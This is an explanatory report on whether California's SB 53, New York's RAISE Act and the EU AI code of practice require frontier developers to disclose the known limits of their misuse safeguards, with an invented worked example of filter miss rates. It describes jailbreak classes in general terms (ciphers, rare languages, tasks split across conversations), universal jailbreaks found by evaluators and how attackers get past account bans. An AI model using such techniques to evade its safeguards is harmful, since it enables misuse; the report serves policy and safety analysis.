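# Do frontier AI transparency laws require developers to disclose the known limits of their misuse safeguards?

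## What residual misuse risk is, and which rules ask developers to report on it

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to document how they assess the dangers of those models and to share the result with the public, an authority, or both. The main examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One danger they cover is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon.

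Safeguards, which the laws call "mitigations", are measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. They make harmful use harder but don't prevent all of it. Residual misuse risk is the risk that remains once all of a developer's safeguards are in place.

Residual misuse risk depends on a model's capabilities, its safeguards, and who gets access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms. Both have the same capabilities, but Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

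Many developers already assess this risk internally. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, companies' published safety frameworks commonly call for two rounds of assessment. The first covers what the model can do before safeguards are added. The second, done after they are added, is a residual risk analysis or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The second round often draws on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. A developer that follows such a framework will therefore usually know something about where its safeguards fail.

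### How safeguards are layered, and why each layer is partial

The innermost layer is the model's own behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they strengthen the refusals by constructing attacks and training the model to resist them. This method needs examples of failure to train on, so it lags behind attackers. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several kinds that have worked. Some put the request in cipher or in a language that was rare in the training data. Others break a harmful task into small questions that each look innocent.

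Filters around the model, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, read its inputs and outputs and block what they recognise as dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them as very effective, though vulnerable to some attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems. It notes that developers may build a filter for one category of request, such as biology, and leave other categories much less protected. Even within a protected category, the institute found some malicious requests that the system answered without a jailbreak.

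The outer layers of safeguards are aimed at the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. The developer also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains its models against them every 24 hours. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes similar safeguards against cyber abuse, with trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. The outer layers are also incomplete. Offline detection works on conversations that have already taken place, and some misuse is hard to spot in a log, especially when the user has spread it over many harmless-looking exchanges. If the developer releases the model's weights for download, the outer layers largely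 stop working, because whoever runs the model can switch the filters off.

The case for combining layers of safeguards is that one may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese: every slice has holes, but a stack blocks most paths through. Misuse can still get through where the holes line up, and a developer can lose a layer without noticing. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, in part by asking it for help evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied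 an updated variant that refused every one.

The versions with full production safeguards refused every request both before and after the repair, because the classifiers caught what the model itself failed to refuse. A test of the finished product alone would therefore have shown a perfect score both times. SecureBio points out that the model's own refusals still matter, because users may bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

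The protection a full stack of safeguards gives depends largely on how much effort it takes to break. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested among models released up to October 2025, but the effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, an expert broke one system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known method, while another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack.

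Newer systems cost even more to jailbreak, though the increase is uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack in the test, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show what an attacker with more money could do.

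### A worked example

Take a filter that misses 1 harmful request in 100. (This number and all others in the example are invented.) A person who sends one harmful request has a 1% chance of getting it past the filter. A person who sends 100 fails every time with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, so the chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. The filter is equally good in all these cases; only the attacker's persistence differs.

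The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same 1% chance of getting through whatever happened before. Real attempts are not independent, and the overall chance of success can be lower or higher than the formula's 63%. If a filter always treats the same text the same way, repeating a blocked request gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than 63%. The filter's misses may also cluster, for example in one little-used language, and anyone who finds the cluster will then get through nearly every time and can tell others how.

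It also matters whether the layers fail independently. Suppose the model refuses nine in ten of the harmful requests that get past the filter. If the two layers fail independently, only 1 request in 1,000 succeeds, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the wording that gets past the filter also gets past the model, the second layer adds nothing and the attacker's chance is still 63%.

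If the developer also bans an account after its third blocked request, a hundred attempts take 34 accounts. Someone who can open that many still has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through, but needs an extra 66 hours if it takes two hours to get each of the 33 replacement accounts past the identity check. Someone who can manage only five accounts gets 15 attempts, and a chance of 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. The ban doesn't change the filter's miss rate. It limits the number of attempts and makes them take more effort, and its value depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

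Clymer and colleagues build their evaluation method around this point. In their main test, the developer tells red-team testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores instead of actually banning them. A separate team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The result is a curve relating hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer then compares the curve with estimates of how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released the model. Those estimates rest on expert judgement, so the final figure is much less certain than the curve.

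Repeated attempts have the same effect in published figures. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt-injection attacks, inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. The data came from developers and covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, the success rate for a single try would be just under 7%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same safeguard, but they would give readers very different impressions.

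### A result, a limit and a judgement

Suppose the developer of the invented filter has to write about it. The developer could report that the filter blocked 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests in its test set. This is an exact measurement of how the filter performed under the test conditions.

The developer could also write that it sent each request only once and only in English, and that the filter checks each conversation separately, so it cannot detect a task split across several. These are known limits, meaning weaknesses, gaps in coverage or untested conditions that the developer knows about when it reports. A limit can be known even if nobody has measured its effect, such as how often split tasks succeed.

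Or the developer could write that it considers the risk of misuse low enough for release, given all its safeguards. If it leaves out the weaknesses that remain, this is an adequacy statement. The conclusion may be sound, since the developer may have weighed the split tasks and concluded that its account monitoring catches most of them. But a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the developer looked for weaknesses at all.

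All three statements can be true of the same filter at once, but none can replace another. The measured result comes closest to revealing a limit, since a 99% block rate implies a 1% miss rate, but a reader needs the test conditions to get from that 1% to the 63%. The adequacy statement contains no figures that a reader could use to calculate a limit.

### The three rules

Both state laws apply to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose corporate group also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Both cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological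 or nuclear weapon. The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, and almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which sets out the amended RAISE Act. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* treats the two laws' scopes as identical except for a few qualifiers in New York's, such as a required link to the state and an exemption for academic research at universities.

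The EU's AI Act sets the duties, and following the code of practice is one way for developers to meet them. A company may decline to sign the code and show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

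| Rule | Who is covered | Main documents due | Who reads them | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers; smaller frontier developers have lighter duties | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | The public; summaries of risks from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
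| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same two documents | The public; summaries of risks from internal use go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | A safety and security framework, and a Model Report for each model | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

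The frontier AI framework is the standing document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The transparency report covers a particular model, and developers may include it in the system card, the longer document on tests, risks and safeguards that many already publish with a model. The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU rules for models on the market before August 2025.

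The table shows that a developer must report, but it is much less clear whether the report must contain the known limits of its safeguards or only a measured result and a statement on their adequacy. Without an obligation, practice is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

The answer may also differ by audience. Publication lets customers, outside researchers and rival developers check a claim or plan around a weakness, but attackers can read it too. A regulator can receive dangerous details in confidence, but everyone else then has to trust the regulator to review them well. The level of detail also matters a lot, because a working jailbreak helps an attacker much more than a sentence admitting that a filter does not connect separate conversations.

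Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful about what they admit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-citizens from using it because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't sort users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The model returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government was reacting to an actual jailbreak and might not have responded this way to a frank paragraph in a system card. But a company that has had to suspend its newest model for nearly three weeks over one weakness will think hard before describing another to the public or a regulator.

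## What the California and New York laws require developers to say about safeguards

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires a developer to disclose where its safeguards fail. Both laws require large frontier developers to describe how they apply and review safeguards, and to summarise the results of their risk assessments. Whether that summary must include a known weakness depends on how one reads a few short clauses and on what the developer has promised in its framework.

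### The clauses on safeguards in SB 53

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, in AGORA's copy of the statute, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters. Three of them concern safeguards:

- applying mitigations, based on the developer's assessments of whether a model has dangerous capabilities (paragraph 3);
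- reviewing "assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company (paragraph 4);
- using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of mitigations (paragraph 5).

These requirements all concern procedure. Paragraph 4 is the only part of the law that mentions the adequacy of safeguards, and it covers how the developer reviews adequacy, not what the review found. A framework also applies to all of a developer's frontier models, and the developer need only review it once a year, so it is unlikely to describe the weakness of a particular filter on a particular model.

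Findings about a particular model belong in the transparency report. Every frontier developer must state seven basic facts there: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these concerns how well the safeguards work. For example, the developer doesn't have to list the languages in which it tested its filters.

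Under section 22757.12(c)(2), large frontier developers must also include "summaries" of four things: the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps taken to fulfil the framework. The law doesn't define a summary or set a minimum length. The list doesn't mention safeguards, their limits, their failures in testing or the risk that remains once they are in place.

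The "other steps" could include a test of safeguards, if the framework calls for one. But a step is an action, so the developer can report it without giving the result, as in "we red-teamed the filter for two weeks." The item on third parties doesn't require results either. If an outside evaluator finds a universal jailbreak, the developer satisfies this item by reporting that the evaluator took part, and to what extent.

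In the invented example, the filter blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in a test that used only English and sent each request once. A minimal report might say that the developer assessed whether the model, with safeguards on, could help someone build a biological weapon, and that it found the risk to be below its threshold. It might add that an outside firm spent a week on the tests and that senior staff reviewed the mitigations before release. This report would have an entry for every item on the list but would omit the 99% figure and the conditions of the test.

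### Whether "results" must include bad results

The best argument against that minimal report is that the word "results" covers failures as well as successes. An assessment of a model with its safeguards on can produce both, and a summary that leaves out the failures is not fair. SB 53 must also be construed liberally, in line with its purposes, and its opening findings call for "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public.

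The legislative record gives this reading some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) is an analysis of the nearly final bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025. It describes a transparency report that must include the results of risk assessments, mitigation steps and evaluations of their effectiveness. It also repeats a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking causing lung cancer, and presents the bill as a way to prevent such concealment. The comparison would apply fairly well to a developer that knows how people get past its filter but doesn't disclose it.

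But the sentence about effectiveness is probably left over from the same committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis from July, which contains an almost identical sentence. At that time, the bill required developers to publish the results of safeguard tests. Legislators had removed that requirement by September, and it does not appear in the September analysis's clause-by-clause account of the bill.

The wording of the statute is a bigger obstacle. "Results" refers to the results of "those assessments", meaning assessments "of catastrophic risks from the frontier model". Legislators named tests of safeguards where they meant to cover them as well. The framework's item on third parties lists the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of mitigations separately, and a court would ordinarily give weight to that difference. Under another clause, a developer is "encouraged, but not required"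 to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. If candid reporting of weaknesses is best practice, this clause suggests that it is voluntary.

The argument from "results" still has some force. Many developers reassess risk with safeguards in place, and testers sometimes get dangerous help from the finished product. If that happens during an assessment of catastrophic risk, an honest summary of the results would probably have to include it.

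The argument doesn't cover limits that nobody has tested. The invented developer never tried its filter in other languages or on a task split across several conversations, so it has no results to report for either. Results can also be more or less specific. "The filter blocked 99% of requests" is a result, but so is "the risk is below our threshold", which is an adequacy statement. Even if a court accepted the argument, readers would see summaries of some measured failures and learn about few of the untested conditions.

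### How a framework binds the developer that wrote it

The framework that SB 53 requires is a more promising route to disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties. Adam Billen, who testified for the bill in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, called it the first legislation that would hold companies to their public commitments on safety testing and transparency.

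How much this achieves depends on what the developer promises. For example, developer A's framework might commit it to at least 200 hours of red-teaming in ten languages before each release, as part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, and to publishing the success rates and a list of the conditions it did not test. Developer B's framework might instead commit it to having a senior committee review the adequacy of mitigations before each release, drawing on internal and external expertise as appropriate.

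Both frameworks arguably satisfy section 22757.12(a), but A breaks the law if it tests for only 50 hours or leaves out the list, while B can meet its commitment by holding one meeting. Because A made the safeguard tests part of its risk assessment, their results also count as "results of those assessments" and belong in its transparency report. B may have no such results to summarise.

The duty is therefore about as demanding as the developer chose to make it. SB 53 also lets a developer like A rewrite its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Nothing in the law prevents the new version from being weaker, though the public would see the change, and that may deter some developers from weakening their frameworks. The penalty also gives developers a reason to be vague, because specific promises are much easier to break.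 A lawyer advising A would probably recommend wording closer to B's.

SB 53's supporters presented it mainly as a way to make existing practice binding. A California State Senate press release describes the bill as codifying the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to create a level playing field. Anthropic argued similarly, in a letter reprinted in the September analysis, that without the law developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

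That is a benefit, but Anthropic overstates its extent in its letter. The company writes that its system cards document "capabilities and limitations", that other laboratories have adopted similar approaches, and that the law will hold all covered models to this standard. The enacted text has no equivalent of "limitations", so a developer that now publishes the limitations of its safeguards could stop without breaching the reporting clauses, unless its framework promises to publish them.

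### New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail"

The RAISE Act is nearly identical on these points. Section 1421 of the General Business Law, as the New York State Senate prints it, lists the same ten matters for the framework and the same four summaries for the transparency report. The main difference is that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

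This would be a problem for developer B, because a sentence about a senior committee and appropriate expertise is hardly a detailed account of how a company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards. B would have to explain what the committee considers, and probably also which tests it relies on and what would lead it to refuse a release.

An explanation like that can reveal limits indirectly. If B writes that it tests its filters with single requests in English, an expert reader can work out that B has not tested other languages or tasks split across several requests, even though B never lists these as weaknesses. A less expert reader would probably miss this.

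However, New York's phrase "in detail" applies only to the framework. For the transparency report, New York, like California, requires only "summaries". New York's law therefore requires developers to disclose more than California's does about their methods, but no more about the results of applying them to a given model.

The New York text also lacks California's sentence merely encouraging disclosures in line with best practice and its instruction to construe the act liberally, so each side of the dispute over "results" has one fewer argument in New York. The state office that administers the New York act can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power no California agency has under SB 53.

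Large developers will usually be active in both states, so most will presumably publish a single framework that satisfies both laws. If they do, New York's stricter wording will in practice apply in California too once it takes effect in January 2027.

### Misuse outside the definition of catastrophic risk

The laws require developers to describe and summarise only their safeguards against catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term determines which known limits could come up in a report.

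The definition sets thresholds for casualties and damage from a single incident. It also requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

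For misuse, that condition leaves a large gap. If a criminal group used a model to find a flaw in hospital software and write ransomware, the attack could cause well over $1 billion in damage and still fall outside the definition because a person directed each step. The same attack would count if the group had given an AI agent the list of targets and let it run unsupervised for a weekend. Many cases in between are uncertain, such as a hacker who approves the plan and then checks on the agent once a day.

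A filter against cyber misuse usually has to stop both attacks that people direct and attacks that the model carries out without supervision, but the reporting duties could cover only its performance against the second kind. The jailbreak that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected cybersecurity. The state laws would cover a weakness like this only if it could lead to a very large unsupervised attack by the model.

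Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It seems sensible to keep a model's ability to recite a textbook out of the reports. The exclusion is less clear when a model assembles steps from forty scientific papers into one working protocol, because each step is public but the whole protocol may not be. The September analysis distinguishes a frontier model from a search engine by this ability, so the committee apparently meant to cover it. A developer could still rely on the exclusion to avoid reporting that its filter lets general virology questions through.

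The definition may also exclude harm spread over many victims. If a model helps scammers take $1,000 each from two million people, the losses total $2 billion but probably don't arise from a single incident. Most such schemes would fall outside the definition anyway, because the scammers would be supervising the model.

Some weaknesses found in excluded areas will still be relevant. A universal jailbreak that testers discover while testing requests for help with ordinary hacking may also make the model help with biological weapons. The developer would then have to consider the jailbreak when assessing catastrophic risk.

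The definition causes a further problem even for weapons. It covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", and a developer that trusts its safeguards may conclude that the released model poses no such risk. The developer must still summarise the assessment and its result, but that result is then only that the risk is low. Neither law expressly requires the developer to publish its reasoning, including the weaknesses it weighed.

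### SB 1047 and the risk of insufficient protection

Earlier versions of these laws went further. The table compares what each version required developers to report about safeguards, and which cyberattacks it covered.

| Version | What developers had to report about safeguards | Which cyberattacks it covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024, vetoed) | The risk that their safety protocol would prove insufficient, to the Attorney General | Attacks on critical infrastructure by a model, or with its precise instructions |
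| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Results of safeguard tests and limitations of the assessments, to the public | Attacks that a model conducts or assists |
| SB 53 as enacted | Procedures, and summaries of risk assessments and their results, to the public | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| RAISE Act as first passed in 2025 | Protections and, in detail, the testing procedure, to the public with redactions | Criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention |
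| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Procedures in detail, and the same summaries as SB 53, to the public | The same as SB 53 as enacted |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, came closest to requiring a report on residual risk. Both houses passed it in August 2024. It would have required the developer of a covered model to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release.

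The final text required this statement to assess the risk that a developer could follow its safety and security protocol (the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework) and still fail to prevent critical harm. The statement also had to cover the nature and magnitude of the harms the model could reasonably cause and explain how the signing officer had verified compliance.

To answer the point about insufficiency, a developer would have had to address whether harm might occur even if it followed its procedures, not just describe them. The bill also covered more misuse by people. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, even if the model only gave "precise instructions" and a human carried them out.

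Still, the clause did not require a list of weaknesses. An "assessment of the risk" could have been a single sentence calling the risk low. And the statement went to the Attorney General, with no duty to publish it. (The bill's official digest lists the protocol and the audit report as exempt from public-records requests, but not the statement, so outsiders might have been able to obtain it.)

Other provisions would have made a one-sentence answer riskier. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. An executive who signed a bland statement would have known that a record of the failures existed and that an auditor might read it.

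Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the parts of his veto message quoted in the July analysis, he criticised it for singling out the largest models, which he said might give the public "a false sense of security", and for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about AI systems. None of these objections concerns the compliance statement. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. SB 53, which took up the subject again in 2025, did not include the statement in its reporting duties.

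### Why California dropped the July 2025 requirements

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its June 2025 report called for transparency about the models' risks, developers' mitigations, and how the two relate. The version of SB 53 in the July analysis largely followed this recommendation. It required developers to describe "in specific detail" how they assessed the effectiveness of their mitigations, and to what degree outsiders could reproduce those assessments.

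The July version of the transparency report was also much more demanding. It had to include the results of any assessment of mitigations, whether by the developer or a contractor. The developer had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether they were independent, and any constraints on what they could test or make public. It also had to explain its decision to release the model, including "any limitations in the assessments" behind that decision.

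Under this text, the developer of the invented filter would have had to publish its 99% result. It would also have had to disclose two limitations of the test, both of which fully qualify as known limits: the developer used only English and sent each request only once.

The requirement originally applied only if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk", which a confident developer could have denied, though the committee's July amendments appear to have removed this condition. It also covered only the limitations of assessments, which don't include every weakness of a safeguard. If a customer's complaint revealed a gap after sound testing, the developer might have argued that it had no limitation to report.

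Legislators cut these provisions in the amendments of 5 September 2025, along with a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The September analysis says they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and describes the changes to the reports only as "simplifying disclosure requirements". It gives no separate reason for dropping the clause on limitations.

In July, industry groups objected to detailed disclosure. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that malicious actors could "exploit disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps", and that detailed reports would make developers lose their competitive edge. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with technology trade groups, compared detailed disclosure to a bank posting the location of its security cameras and the routines of its guards online. It also worried that a developer that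 had published a specific mitigation might feel bound to keep it when a better one became available.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies proposed dropping the separate transparency report and letting developers rely on existing documents such as model cards, "requiring only a high-level summary of evaluations" and of any third-party involvement. The enacted law is very close to that proposal. It keeps the report but lets developers include it in a system card, and it requires summaries of assessments, results and third-party involvement. In September the same groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail and moving to summaries, but they still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

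The security argument is a strong reason not to publish a working jailbreak or a precise description of what a filter misses. It is a much weaker objection to the July text, which already allowed developers to redact whatever was necessary to protect public safety or their own cybersecurity. The trade groups cited a warning from the Working Group's report, but according to the passage they quoted, companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security and should take care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities. A developer that admits it tested only in English does hint at where an attacker might try next, but the hint is of little use because attackers already know that rarely used languages can work.

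The definition of catastrophic risk narrowed over the same period. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight. It also counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The trade groups objected that ordinary software can also assist in a cyberattack. They suggested excluding publicly available data and contributions that were not material, and the enacted definition excludes both.

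Politics probably mattered as much as the merits. Billen testified that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so the sponsors had good reason to accept a weaker text that he would sign. The San Francisco Public Press was more critical and judged that the bill was strongest when it reached the Assembly committee. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it became law on 29 September.

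### How New York's act came to match California's

The first version of the RAISE Act relied less on disclosure. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, which did not require a transparency report. It required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol that described their protections and, in detail, how they tested whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through misuse. Developers also had to record specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, but did not have to publish those records.

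The bill's main protection against weak safeguards was a ban on large developers releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that knew its safeguards had failures serious enough to create that risk would have broken the law by releasing the model, even if it fully disclosed them. The bill also prohibited knowingly making materially misleading "omissions", a word that does not appear in the current act.

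City & State (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing a complete rewrite of the act, almost identical to SB 53. Legislators considered it too weak, and negotiations stalled for a time. Legislative leaders then won some additions, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. The words "in detail" may be one of those additions, since California's enacted text lacks them. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that she signed the bill containing the rewrite in March 2026.

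In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the act as a victory over technology firms that had spent millions on lobbying. By contrast, the industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the act because it largely followed California's law and so spared companies from differing state rules.

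The rewrite of New York's bill had mixed effects on the disclosure of known limits. It added a requirement to publish a report on each new model with at least a summary of the results. But it dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to keep replicable test records, and the express prohibition on misleading omissions. California's July draft of SB 53 had included a clause on limitations, but that clause was removed before Hochul used the bill as her starting point.

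## What the EU code requires, and who gets to read it

Unlike both state laws, the EU code of practice requires developers that sign its safety chapter to describe the limitations of their safeguards in the Model Report for each model. Developers send that report to the AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary. The code does not expressly require the summary to mention limitations.

### The clause on limitations

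The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's final text, which dates from July 2025. Measure 7.3, point (2), requires the Model Report to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they meet Measure 5.1, and "their limitations". Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example.

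The clause therefore requires a developer to argue that its safeguards are strong enough and, in the same passage, to say where they are weak.

The meaning of "limitations" is open to some dispute, but the stronger reading includes known jailbreaks. The word comes straight after the requirement on jailbreaks, and the code's recitals call for reading every measure in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A description that left out known jailbreaks would do little for that objective. A developer might make the weaker argument that the clause covers only the drawbacks of a technique and not holes that an attacker can use, because the code's only example is a training method that makes later instances of bad behaviour harder to identify.

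A more serious problem is that the clause doesn't specify how much detail a developer must give. A developer could write that "determined attackers may sometimes get past our filters", which describes a limitation but is true of every filter. The recitals say that the detail in a report should be proportionate to the risk, so that sentence is probably not enough for a model that could help with a biological weapon. Several other measures also require information that makes it hard for a developer to disclose so little.

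The code covers more kinds of misuse than the state laws do. Its list of risks includes "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", with no condition about human oversight, so it would probably cover the human-directed ransomware attack that the state laws leave out. For biological and other weapons, the code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

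The EU code may also cover more models than the state laws do. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. However, the experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

### One biology safeguard, measure by measure

Suppose the developer of the invented filter signs the code and tests its safeguards harder than before. The numbers here are again invented. The developer gives red-team testers 200 tasks that would help someone make a biological weapon, and lets them split each task across several conversations. With every safeguard off, the testers get the model to complete 180. With the filter, trained refusals and account monitoring all on, they get it to complete 15 without triggering an alert. All the testing is in English.

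The code effectively requires a test like this. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to accept the risk depends on the safeguards, the more thoroughly they must be tested. Here the decision depends on them almost entirely, because the model completes 90% of the tasks without them. The testing must include attacks such as jailbreaks, and Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good as potential misusers at getting dangerous help from the model. The developer's earlier test would fall well short of that standard because it sent each request only once.

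Under Measure 4.1, the developer must set out and justify in its framework the criteria it uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose it accepts the risk only if testers complete no more than 10% of the tasks undetected. The result of 15 in 200, or 7.5%, is below that limit, but the measure also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well the safeguards work, including the chance that people will circumvent them. With only 200 tasks, a 95% confidence interval around 7.5% reaches about 12%, even before allowing for other languages or for attackers who learn. The developer could hardly claim to have a margin, and Measure 4.2 forbids it to release a model whose risk it has not found acceptable.

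So the developer starts linking accounts that share payment details and repeats the test. The testers now complete 4 tasks, or 2%, and the upper end of the interval is only about 5%. The gap between 5% and 10% is the margin for everything the test did not cover.

The code does not set the 10% limit or the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". A developer that wanted an easier test could have chosen a limit of 20% and released the first version, but it would have had to justify that limit in a framework that the AI Office receives unredacted.

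Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including details of the safety margin. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This developer might write that its reasoning would fail if attackers found a cheap way to open accounts that share no payment details, or if attacks succeeded much more often in a test in another language. Such conditions can be more informative than a list of weaknesses because they identify which ones the decision to accept the risk depends on.

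Under Measure 7.3, point (1)(d), the report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, meaning one whose capabilities skilled testers have drawn out as far as they can. In the example, these risks are 2% and 90%, so a reader can see that nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards and that their failure would be serious. For a much weaker model the figures might be 2% and 4%, and a flaw in the same filter would matter far less. But Measure 3.4 lets developers express risk estimates in words, so a developer could report the comparison as "low" against "high".

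Other parts of point (1) make it harder to rely on such labels. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how the developer ran and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The 15 successes in the first test would arguably belong in the report, since they show how much depends on linking accounts.

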